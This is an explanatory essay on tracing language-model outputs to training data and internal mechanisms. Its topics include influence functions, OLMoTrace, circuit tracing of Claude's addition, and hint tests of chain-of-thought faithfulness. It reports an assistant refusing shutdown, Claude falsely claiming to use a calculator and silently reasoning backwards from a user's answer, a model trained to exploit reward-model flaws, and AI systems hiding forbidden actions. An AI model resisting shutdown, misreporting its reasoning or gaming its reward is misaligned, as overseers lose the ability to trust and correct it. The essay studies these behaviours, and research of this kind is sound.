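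A test with translations makes it harder to argue that the large model stitched its reply together from phrases in its training documents. In Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), researchers translated the shutdown exchange into Korean and Turkish, then measured how much the same ten English passages influenced the translated versions. The influence grew considerably with model size, even though an English passage and a Korean reply share almost no words.

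No single passage had much influence on the reply. In the 52-billion-weight model, influences above 0.1 were rare, and an influence of 0.1 corresponds to making the whole reply about 10% more probable. Any particular reply of several sentences is so improbable that a 10% increase explains very little of it. The influence was spread unevenly across many passages. For the outputs that Grosse and colleagues checked in a 22-billion-weight model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence. They also found no near-copies of the reply's sentences, although their word-based filter should have turned up any that existed.

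The reply is better explained by a great many passages, each of which made it slightly more likely, than by *2010: Odyssey Two* alone. The most influential passages found were often about machines or people facing an end.

### What the list leaves open

Grosse and colleagues conclude that their results support imitation, at a fairly abstract level, and are weak evidence against sophisticated planning. They saw no influential passages about complex plans, but they point out that a model could have learned to plan from so many examples that none reached the top of the list. They prefer imitation partly because it is the simpler hypothesis.

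Their method also has several limits:

- The assistant that wrote the reply was larger than any of the four models they analysed. Because the influential documents changed so much with size, they are unsure how far the results apply to it.
- They studied models that had been through pre-training only. The assistant had also been through post-training, which could have made refusals of this kind more or less common.
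- They included only the layers that process each token separately and left out attention, the part of the network that moves information between tokens.
- They searched a fraction of the training text, so they probably missed passages with more influence than the Hal scene.
- The estimate is local. It describes small changes around the finished model and would miss any sudden reorganization during training, such as the switch from memorizing to using a rule in the clock-addition network.

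The second limit matters most for explaining why the assistant refused. The researchers say their analysis addresses how the reply became one that a pre-trained model might give, not why the finished assistant chose it over another. The Hal scene might also have raised the probability of a reply in which the assistant agrees to be shut down, since a talking computer in a story might say either. In that case, the scene would help explain why the assistant spoke like a character, but not why the character refused. To test this, researchers would need to measure each passage's influence on both replies and take the difference.

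A list of influential documents also cannot rule out a preference for avoiding shutdown. Stories in the training data would be equally influential whether they gave the model a lasting tendency to avoid shutdown or only a part to recite. People get some of their preferences from books too. Whether the model has a preference depends on what it does in other situations, including ones where avoiding shutdown takes more than writing a sentence.

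An experiment that changed the training text gives better evidence that text about AI can shape how a model behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on varying amounts of text about AI systems. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against its developers' or users' intentions, noticeably increased misaligned behaviour. Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened both effects but did not remove them. Like the experiments that varied how often a made-up task appeared in training, this one shows causation because the researchers controlled the training text.

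However, their result is about how often a behaviour occurs. It makes the role-playing account of the shutdown reply more believable but doesn't trace that reply to anything. The same caution applies to Anthropic's more recent statement, which The Next Web (2026) quotes, that internet text about self-preserving AI was the source of Claude's behaviour in blackmail tests.

### Documents that teach a method

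An influence ranking is more informative when researchers compare it with rankings for other outputs. Ruis and colleagues ranked the same documents for every question, so they could check whether a document that influenced one answer also influenced others.

When a document made the solution to one mathematical question more likely, it usually did the same for other questions of the same type, such as slope problems with different numbers. This is what one would expect if the model had learned from the document a method that works for all of them. Most factual questions showed no such correlation, since a page that gives the height of Mount Everest doesn't help a model answer what year a library opened.

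The mathematical questions also looked alike, which could have produced the correlation by itself. Ruis and colleagues therefore wrote control questions that resembled the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning, and these mostly showed no correlation. The researchers did find that some of the effect came from how the solutions laid out their steps.

Individual documents also had less influence on the mathematical answers than on the factual ones, after adjusting for how much information each answer contained. Code was unusually important, and material from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, was about ten times as common among the top-ranked documents for mathematical questions as in the training data overall.

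In the larger model, the top-ranked documents held a bigger share of the total influence for mathematical answers than for factual ones, which doesn't fit well with the idea that mathematical answers draw on a broader base of documents. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a fact may need to appear many times in training before a model memorizes it, but they also think the result could be noise. For the question where influence was most concentrated, the top document was unrelated.

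Ruis and colleagues tested their method by removing documents, but only on a smaller problem. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model (trained it further on a limited set of examples) to do reasoning and reading comprehension. Then they deleted the examples their method ranked as most influential and repeated the fine-tuning without them. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they deleted the same number at random. Nobody has run this check on the pre-training documents behind the slope answers or the shutdown reply, because it would require pre-training a large model again.

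Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested influence functions on several tasks in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* and got consistently poor results in most settings. They blame errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged, and a problem with how influence functions are defined. Influence functions start from how a document changes the model's weights, but a change in the weights need not produce a matching change in the model's behavior.

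More computing power would not resolve this last objection. The problem is probably less serious when researchers are explaining the probability of one fixed reply, which follows directly from the weights, than when they are explaining a broad behaviour such as refusing harmful requests. But it still means that a high influence score is a hypothesis about a document until someone tests it by changing the training data.

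### Searching for the same words

Because influence functions require so much computation, some researchers have turned to plain text search. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool that compares a reply from an OLMo model with everything the model was trained on, including the post-training data. The largest model it covers was trained on 3.2 billion documents, containing 4.6 trillion tokens. A search takes about 4.5 seconds.

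The tool is fast because it uses an index prepared in advance. The index lists every position in the training text in alphabetical order of the words that follow, so the tool can look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. For each starting point in the reply, it finds the longest stretch that occurs word for word in the training data. It keeps the stretches least likely to occur by chance, which tend to be long or contain rare words, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by how many important words they share with the whole conversation.

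In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the model wrote a Tolkien-style story containing the line "I'm going on an adventure", and the tool found the same line in fan fiction about hobbits. In another example, the model solved a competition problem in combinatorics, and the tool found a line of its calculation in the post-training data.

Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents they find as causes of the output. The model may have learned the hobbit line from another copy, or from the many similar lines that don't match exactly. If the influence results are right, the tool would also be a poor way to trace the shutdown reply. It would find phrases such as "continue existing" but miss the Hal scene, which shares few words with the reply. Its results would resemble the list of influential documents for the small model, whatever the size of the model that wrote the reply.

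Even where copying is plausible, small edits can make the source harder to find. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable. But each new name breaks the match, so on snippets longer than 15 tokens it scored between 29.7 and 45.3 percentage points below a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranks.

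*OLMoTrace* has also been useful for showing which parts of an output contain little copied text. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied it to an OLMo model's answers to moral questions. Of the words that matched the training data, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision itself. The decision is probably much shorter than the reasoning before it, which would explain some of the difference. Still, a user who saw the highlighted matches would learn where the model got its phrasing but almost nothing about where it got its decision.

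### Testing whether a method found the right documents

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes two main ways to test data attribution methods. Researchers can retrain models on random subsets of the data and check whether a method predicted how the models' outputs would change. They can also check whether the method finds documents they already know to be the source of an output.

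It is hard to identify the source of a model's answer in ordinary text because the internet contains many copies of most facts. *DataDignity* (2026) deals with this by using invented encyclopedia articles. The researchers train existing models further on the articles, ask questions that only the articles can answer, and test whether each attribution method can pick out the right article from the whole collection. The collection includes decoys that look similar but never count as correct. This works for facts, but it would be much harder for a tone or an attitude, as in the shutdown reply, because there may be no single right document.

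Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) used retraining to check their own method, DABGO, in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*. DABGO estimates how a document affects an output by measuring the reverse, how the output would affect the document. The researchers make two copies of the model, train one briefly towards the output and the other away from it, and measure how well each copy predicts every training document. A document counts as influential if the copies differ greatly in how well they predict it. The method assumes that a document and an output influence each other about equally.

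The researchers compared DABGO with three other methods. BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with the output, giving more weight to rare words. Gecko uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. TrackStar uses gradients, as influence functions do. The researchers tested the methods on two small models they had trained themselves, one on Wikipedia summaries and one on books from Project Gutenberg. To score a method, they took the documents it ranked highest, trained the model on them for one more step, and recorded how much the probability of the output changed, in either direction.

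| Method | Wikipedia, top document | Wikipedia, top 20 | Books, top document | Books, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random documents | 1.6% | 8.9% | 42.9% | 42.8% |
| BM25 (shared words) | 159.1% | 68.3% | 75.7% | 104.4% |
| Gecko (similar meaning) | 43.5% | 14.5% | 127.5% | 258.5% |
| TrackStar (gradients) | 3.9% | 10.3% | 61.7% | 60.6% |
| DABGO | 133.8% | 76.7% | 98.3% | 470.7% |

Simple word matching found the best single document for factual sentences, where the output and its source often use the same terms. It did much worse than DABGO on literary style when each method could pick 20 documents. On Wikipedia, TrackStar, the method closest to an influence function, was barely better than choosing at random. But Berdoz and colleagues had left out one of TrackStar's components, as its developers did for free-form text.

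This score may favour DABGO, since both rely on the effects of a few small training steps. So Berdoz and colleagues also removed the top 20, 50 or 100 documents and retrained the model from scratch. Removing the documents DABGO chose made the outputs harder for the retrained model to predict than removing those chosen by any other method. This is direct evidence of influence, which very few attribution studies provide. However, the test covered only four generated sentences from a model trained on 2 million tokens, and OLMo's training data is about two million times larger.

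Word matching and embeddings also have a limitation that the scores in the table don't measure. They compare two texts without using any information about the model that wrote one of them. If an 810-million-weight model and a 52-billion-weight model both produced the shutdown reply, these methods would return the same documents for both and would miss the contrast between church history and Hal.

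### Models built to show their sources

Another approach is to design a model so that its outputs are easier to trace. *DEBUGLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes models with 8 billion weights that were trained to name the dataset behind an answer. Each of five datasets had its own tag, and the model learned to add the right tag after its answer whenever the prompt began with a special marker. On new questions, it named the correct dataset about 96% of the time.

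A separate, much smaller model that learned to sort answers by dataset was right about 98% of the time. It had no access to the model that wrote the answers, so a correct tag does not show that a model used information about its own training. Mo and colleagues partly addressed this problem by turning two of the datasets into multiple-choice questions with single-letter answers. The outside methods then mostly failed, while their model continued to do well. But their model still had the question as input, which may reveal the dataset by itself. A tag is a very short self-explanation and needs the same kind of testing as any other.

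*Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) changes the last stage of the network instead. Its model, PRISM, builds each prediction mostly by adding up contributions from a small number of "prototypes", and training keeps each prototype close to a cluster of similar passages in the training data. When a story says that a broken thing "can be fixed with a little", the possible next words include "glue", "love" and "patience", and a user can see which prototypes made each one more likely. Tracing a prediction to training data is about 500 times faster than with standard methods that use the same amount of memory. The models had up to 1.6 billion weights and scored either higher than ordinary models or at most 2.5 percentage points lower.

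PRISM adds a remainder for whatever the prototypes leave out, and when the remainder is large, the explanation is incomplete. The rest of the network is ordinary, so the prototypes show what went into the final choice of a word but not how the model arrived at that combination of prototypes.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar but larger model, Steerling-8B. It links each output to parts of the prompt, to a library of over 33,000 labelled concepts, and to training data. Its average benchmark score is within about 10% of similar-sized models that took between 2 and 16 times as much computation to train. A user could trace a refusal to be shut down to a concept, look up training passages similar to it, and then suppress the concept to see whether the refusal goes away. The last step is the valuable one because it tests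 whether the concept contributed to the refusal, though it doesn't test whether the passages did, which the model finds by similarity.

These designs help less with a reply from an existing model. Ley and colleagues added useful prototypes to a finished model by training it further, but the prototypes were clearest when the whole model learned with them from the start. To get the clearest prototypes, a company would have to train its next model this way and accept the cost.

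### How far the methods agree

The choice of method would matter less if several methods pointed to the same documents. Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 methods in November in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026). The methods fall into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from a separate model, and shared words. They fine-tuned seven models of up to 8 billion weights on five datasets each, and had every method score 1,000 documents.

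Methods from different families mostly disagreed. The rankings from gradients and from embeddings had almost no correlation. Schoenegger and Roth also tried the easier test of using one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only within a family, and between families it passed 65% only for embeddings and shared words. The pattern was much the same for every model, so it doesn't seem to be specific to one set-up.

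Even gradient-based methods agreed only partly with each other. Results from influence functions and simpler gradient methods were good predictors of which of two documents the other would select, but their full rankings had a negligible correlation. So two researchers who both reported using gradients could publish quite different lists.

Schoenegger and Roth also read some of the documents the methods had grouped together. Word matching often matched on instructions that recur throughout a dataset, such as a template asking the model to adopt a persona. The other methods tended to group examples by the kind of response. Some of them grouped refusals of unsafe requests with statements of the model's knowledge cutoff date. These topics are unrelated, but in both cases the assistant is describing its own limits. Applied to the shutdown reply, a method like this might well return other refusals,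 whereas word matching returned sentences about existing.

The study measured agreement, not accuracy, so it doesn't show which family is right. The families may measure different things, and Schoenegger and Roth suggest that a full account of influence would have to combine them. The best choice may also depend on the purpose. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) points out that the documents that most influenced a model in the past need not be the best ones to train it on next, so a method that is good at selecting data is not necessarily good at explaining outputs.

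For now, a claim that a reply came from science fiction is incomplete without the name of the method used to trace it, and it is much stronger if someone has retrained the model with the science fiction removed or added. Schoenegger and Roth also warn that a person acting in bad faith could try several methods and report only the one that supports the claim they wanted to make.

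## How a model adds 36 and 59, and how it says it does

Training documents can suggest where a model learned to add, but they don't show how it adds. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, computes its answers. They asked it for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered "95". When they asked how it got that, it replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9).

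Most people learn this method at school, and it does give 95. But the researchers found that one group of components inside the model estimated the sum at somewhere near 92, while another computed its last digit, 5. The model combined the two to get 95. None of the steps they traced corresponds to carrying a 1.

Both explanations sound reasonable. The second is more trustworthy only if the method that produced it is sound, and that method is fairly indirect.

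### From neurons to an attribution graph

Besides attention, each layer of a language model has a large set of artificial neurons, which work on each token separately. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. In *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a second network that imitates the neurons but is built from parts that are easier to understand, called features. One feature might be active on text about Texas, and another just before the model names a capital city.

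The network for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Its training minimized the sum of two quantities:

(neurons' output − features' output)² + λ × (penalty for active features)

The first term makes the copy accurate, the second keeps the number of active features small enough for a person to study, and λ sets the balance between them. Because the two goals conflict, the copy is never exact. For Haiku, the average error was 21.7%. When the researchers replaced all the neurons with features in a smaller, 18-layer model, the most probable next token stayed the same on only about half of their test prompts.

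To explain a single output, they build a graph for that prompt:

1. They run the real model and record which features are active.
2. Wherever the features' output differs from the neurons' output, they add an "error node" that makes up the difference.
3. They copy the model's attention pattern, which determines how much each token draws on the others, and hold it fixed. The resulting "replacement model" now gives exactly the same output as the real one on this prompt.
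4. They calculate the strength of the link between each pair of features.
5. They remove the nodes and links with little influence on the output, label the remaining features by reading texts on which they are active, and group similar features by hand.

The calculation in the fourth step is simple:

link from *s* to *t* = activity of *s* × weight of the connection from *s* to *t*

With attention fixed, the strengths of the links into a feature add up to its total input. If a Texas feature gets 6 units from the features for "Dallas" and 1 from the features for "state", then the "Dallas" features account for six sevenths of its input.

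The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of links. The pruning in the last step typically removes nine out of ten nodes and reduces the behaviour the graph explains by about 20%.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph has links from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin. It also has direct links from Dallas to Austin. So the model seems to have used both two-step reasoning and a shortcut.

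A graph describes only the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the links in Claude itself after settling on their labels and groups. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, Claude completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

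When the researchers replaced Claude's features for Texas with its features for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". They had found the California features by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. For places that are not American states, they sometimes had to activate the substituted features more strongly, perhaps because such places fit less well into this set of links.

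If the shortcut had fully determined the answer, changing Texas would have left "Austin" in place. But the test does not measure how much each route contributed to the original answer, because the researchers pushed the features well outside their normal activity. They set suppressed features to a negative multiple of their original value, which is a bigger change than setting them to zero.

### Two paths to 95

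Addition is unusually easy to study because researchers can check what a feature does on every problem of a given kind. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated each feature.

For 36 + 59, the path for size goes from "add something near 57" to "something near 36 plus something near 60", then to "the sum is near 92". The path for the last digit goes from "ends in 9" to "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", then to "the sum ends in 5". A rough size and a last digit together determine the answer, since only one of any ten consecutive numbers ends in 5. If the sum is between 88 and 97, it must be 95.

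The features in the middle of each path work like entries in a memorized addition table, each for a particular combination of inputs. The model needs this intermediate step because a feature only adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total passes a threshold, which isn't enough to detect a particular sum directly from the two numbers. For example, a feature for "the sum is 5" would have to be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Taken together, those two problems have the same inputs as 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two both pass the threshold, at least one of the other two must pass it as well, even though 1 + 3 is 4 and 2 + 4 is 6.

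The model also uses the table entries outside arithmetic questions. The feature for 6 + 9 was active in lists of astronomical measurements, where a start time and a typical duration predict the end time, and in academic citations. For example, the journal *Polymer* began in 1960, and its volume 36 came out in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced the 6 + 9 feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

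They tested the paths for 36 + 59 in a similar way. When they suppressed the feature for "ends in 6", the model confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to itself to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise against reading much into the exact numbers.

The answer of 98 doesn't rule out carrying, because the school method also gives 98 for 39 + 59. Suppressing each path separately gives better evidence. Carrying makes the tens digit depend on the ones digits, because 3 + 5 is only 8 without the 1 carried from 6 + 9. But when the researchers suppressed the last-digit features, the features for size stayed mostly intact, including the one for "near 92". Suppressing the features for size likewise didn't affect the last-digit path. The two calculations therefore seem to have run in parallel.

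The model's own explanation is therefore partly right. The model did use the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5, but its description of the tens does not match how it got the 9. Lindsey and colleagues also traced the "95" in the conversation where the model gave its explanation and found the same features, so the model had not switched methods there.

### Why the model describes carrying

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, had already argued that we should expect this kind of mismatch, since a self-explanation is only more predicted text. A real explanation would have to draw on the weights, internal activity or training data behind the answer, which is impossible if the model has no access to them when it writes the explanation. Asking for the answer and the explanation in the same prompt may improve the answer, but it doesn't give the model that access. Sarkar calls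 such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they appear to describe.

This argument doesn't explain why the model described carrying in particular. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that models learn to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people have written, and those describe carrying the 1. Models learn to do arithmetic through training that makes correct sums more probable, whatever method that produces, so the method doesn't have to match the description. Anthropic offers the imitation explanation only as a possibility, and the graph for the conversation traced the answer "95", not the words "carried the 1".

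Sarkar's argument is weakest in its assumption about access. Attention lets a model draw on its internal states at earlier tokens, and those states include some of the intermediate results that led to "95". A model could in principle learn to report them, and some evidence suggests that models have a degree of self-knowledge. An explanation can also be right without any access. If Claude had learned to add by carrying, the same reply would have been accurate, and so would a textbook's description of carrying. The addition case shows that a fluent and mathematically correct self-explanation can be wrong about the model, which is a weaker claim than the one in Sarkar's title.

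Sarkar also argues that these texts can be useful, because people usually want to know whether an answer is right and what to do if it isn't. Claude's reply is useful in this way, since anyone can follow the steps on paper and confirm that the sum is 95.

It doesn't work when the reader has nothing to check. Sarkar gives the example of the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that they were and that legal databases contained them. Sarkar recommends that chatbots warn users that they can't explain their own behaviour, then offer arguments for and against the answer. References that users can look up are better still, because they don't depend on the model.

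### Three chains of thought

The model described carrying the 1 after it had answered, so the description can't have influenced the answer. A chain of thought can influence the answer because the model writes it first. Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to check three chains of thought from the same model.

In the first case, Claude had to find the square root of 0.64 as part of a problem. The graph showed that it computed the square root of 64, as it said it did.

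The second problem required the cosine of 23423, which Claude can't work out directly. Claude wrote that it had used a calculator, but it didn't have one, and the graph contained no sign of a calculation. Lindsey and colleagues think it was guessing. They can't rule out a calculation that their method missed. Even a guess could use some knowledge, for example that the cosine of a random number is most likely to be close to 1 or −1.

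In the third, the user asked for a calculation that involved multiplying the same cosine by 5, and said they had got 4 by hand. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to get 4. According to the graph, it had found 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5. The true cosine is about 0.76 with the angle in radians, so a reader could easily have taken 0.8 for an honest approximation.

The researchers confirmed this by suppressing the features for "4", "5" and "divide by 5". Suppressing each one moved the model's output away from 0.8. They also changed the user's suggested answer. In the cosine problem, Claude's reasoning consistently ended at the new suggestion. In the square root problem, it always arrived at 8, though sometimes after second-guessing itself.

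Anyone can run the test with changed suggestions, without access to the model's internals. The graph also shows how the suggestion entered the reasoning, through a division that Claude never wrote down. It does not explain why Claude relied on the suggestion, because that depends on attention. The researchers knew roughly what they were looking for when they studied these prompts, so the three cases do not show how common each kind of reasoning is, and measuring that takes experiments with hints on many questions.

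### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, which they describe as a biased sample that captures only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic estimates that understanding a graph takes a few hours, even for a prompt of only tens of words.

The method's most serious gap is that it copies attention without explaining it. When the researchers asked Claude in what year the Second World War ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C, it correctly chose B. The graph attributes this to a feature that is active on tokens following "(B)", but doesn't show how the model knew that 1945 was right. With further investigation, the researchers found three features that mark the correct option and confirmed that these features mattered, but they could only guess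 at the rest of the mechanism.

Error nodes cause a different problem, because they stand for parts of the computation that the features don't capture. In one test, a user used scrambled spelling to ask for malicious software, and Claude refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

The graphs also leave out inactive features, and sometimes a feature's inactivity explains the output. Claude's "can't answer" features are on by default, and a familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, switches them off. To explain why Claude answers a question about Jordan, researchers have to notice that these features are inactive, which they did by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin". When Lindsey and colleagues looked for signs that Claude plans its rhymes in advance, they found them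 in about half of the poems. They don't know whether Claude failed to plan the others or whether they lacked the features needed to detect the planning.

The interventions have limits too. Some are bound to agree with the graph because of how the researchers carry them out, so Lindsey and colleagues put most weight on changes in the model's output. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to the replacement model and the real one and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean they pointed in the same direction. The differences grew considerably over further layers.

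Even if suppressing a feature clearly changes the output, that doesn't prove the feature was the main cause. Anthropic researchers trained one model to exploit known flaws in the systems that score models' replies during training, including a supposed preference for chocolate in recipes. When a user asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, this model answered "Chocolate". Suppressing the features for the scoring flaws changed the answer to "vegetables", but the graph showed only a weak path from those features to "Chocolate". Stronger paths came from ordinary recipe features, which training had apparently linked directly to chocolate.

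### Circles, helices and addition tables

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three other models, all mid-sized, and describe addition quite differently in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They found that these models represent numbers on a helix, a spiral that rises as the numbers get larger and completes a turn at regular intervals, such as every ten numbers. They propose that the models add with a "Clock" algorithm, which combines the positions of the two numbers much as one adds hours on a clock face.

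Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes something similar in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model. A group of neurons in one layer represents each number by its position on several circles, then adds the positions on each circle separately. For 36 + 59, the circles would give these results:

| Circle | 36 | 59 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 steps | 1 | 4 | 0 |
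| 10 steps | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 steps | 36 | 59 | 95 |

Goodfire suspects that the model needs all the rows, even though the last seems sufficient, because neighbouring numbers are so close together on a large circle that they are hard to tell apart. Llama uses the same neurons to work out dates. To find the month six months after August, it turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February. Goodfire tested this by changing the sum inside the model, and the month changed as predicted. But the change to the sum was many times stronger than anything that occurs naturally, and Goodfire calls its account compelling but incomplete.

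These descriptions overlap with the one for Claude. A feature that is active whenever a number ends in 6 marks one position on the ten-step circle, and an imprecise hundred-step circle could represent rough size much as Claude's path does. In each account, the model does several calculations in parallel and combines them without carrying digits. Ameisen and colleagues regard their features as essentially high- and low-precision versions of the Clock method.

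However, some of Claude's features don't fit on a circle, such as one for numbers that begin with 95. Ameisen and colleagues say that their features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation, and that some of the less clear features may be side effects of an underlying circular representation. Because the studies used different models, it is hard to tell whether they found one mechanism and described it in different ways or found several related ones.

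### Whether only one explanation fits

Statisticians call something identifiable if the evidence could, in principle, single out one answer. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that researchers need to ask whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable. Their title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The neuroscientists had tested so many locations that some matched by chance, and the analysis didn't correct for this.

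Méloux and colleagues point to similar results in AI. Several common methods, including some that intervene on the network, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The researchers recommend treating each explanation as an uncertain estimate and testing it against specific alternatives.

The addition result meets this standard reasonably well when the alternative is carrying. The two explanations predict different effects on the size of the sum when the last-digit path fails, and the experiment favoured separate paths. But the result would be much the same whether the model used an addition table or a set of circles. The evidence counts against Claude's own explanation, that it carries, but doesn't establish exactly which mechanism it uses instead.

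In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that modern networks are much less tangled than most researchers think, so researchers can study a model's neurons directly instead of using a replacement model. In a preliminary check of Qwen3-32B, an open model, about 90% of neurons had one main job when positive and negative activity were counted separately. Cammarata presents his claim as a working hypothesis, and the percentage depends on what counts as one job. If he is right, researchers could avoid the errors a replacement model introduces, but they would still have to explain attention and show how the neurons work together to produce an answer.

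### Narrower aims

Anthropic's interpretability team no longer focuses mainly on fully understanding how models work by breaking them into components (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 3 December 2026). It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on research that describes models at other levels of abstraction. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025).

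One reason Lindsey gives is that written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and someone has to find out why. The answer often depends on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or which part of the situation drove its decision.

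Answering these questions doesn't require a map of the whole computation. Lindsey and colleagues had already concluded in 2025 that such a map would have to be an overwhelmingly large graph to describe a model's mechanisms faithfully.

Some of the team's newer tools are simpler. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens" that uses a single linear calculation at each layer to read out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did, though they call the result preliminary. On the Dallas prompt, a tool like this might show that the model represents Texas before it answers. Researchers would still have to replace that representation with one of California to find out whether the answer depends on it.

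## Hints that change the answer but go unmentioned

In the cosine problem, Claude worked backwards from the user's suggested answer without saying so. Attribution graphs take too long to read to show how often models do this, so researchers use a simpler method, the hint test. They add hints to many questions, pick out the cases where the hint changed the answer, and count how many of those explanations mention the hint. The test requires no access to a model's internals, and it is the main source of claims that chains of thought are unfaithful.

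### How the hint test works

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C."
3. Keep the question only if the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint's influence. Another language model usually does the checking.

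The result is a simple fraction:

mention rate = switches where the reasoning mentions the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted option

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right without a hint. Researchers ask those 80 again with a hint that points to a wrong option. The model keeps its correct answer on 50 questions, switches to the hinted option on 24, and picks another wrong option on 6. Its chain of thought mentions the hint in 6 of the 24 switches, so the mention rate is 25%. The 50 unchanged answers don't count because the hint may not have affected them.

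Answers vary from run to run, so a few of the 24 switches might have happened without the hint. Suppose the researchers ask the 80 questions once more without the hint, and the model picks the hinted option on four of them. Then only about 20 of the switches are due to the hint, and nobody can tell which 20. If the model didn't mention the hint in any of the four accidental switches, the true rate of mentioning it is 6 ÷ 20 = 30%.

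*CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions, where a model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) instead estimates how much each hint changes the probability of an answer. For each question, three small models produce 200 to 500 responses without a hint and the same number with a hint from a professor, a friend or a dog.

### The first results

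Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, the researchers began the prompt with several solved multiple-choice questions, with the options reordered so that the correct answer was always (A). GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose (A) for the next question, and wrote detailed reasoning for it even when it was wrong. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and that accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

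A person might also start to favour (A) without noticing why. Many later hints state the answer outright, and leaving one of those out of an explanation is harder to excuse. Chen, Benton and colleagues tested reasoning models with such hints in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

In a separate study, Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model. Training a model to reason at length may therefore make it more likely to mention hints. But DeepSeek-R1's scores in the two studies differ by 20 percentage points, so a mention rate depends on the particular set of hints as well as the model.

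Many researchers still treat a chain of thought as a record of how the model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025. By that classification, 21.7% built a method or safety argument on this assumption, including 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

### Models from 2026

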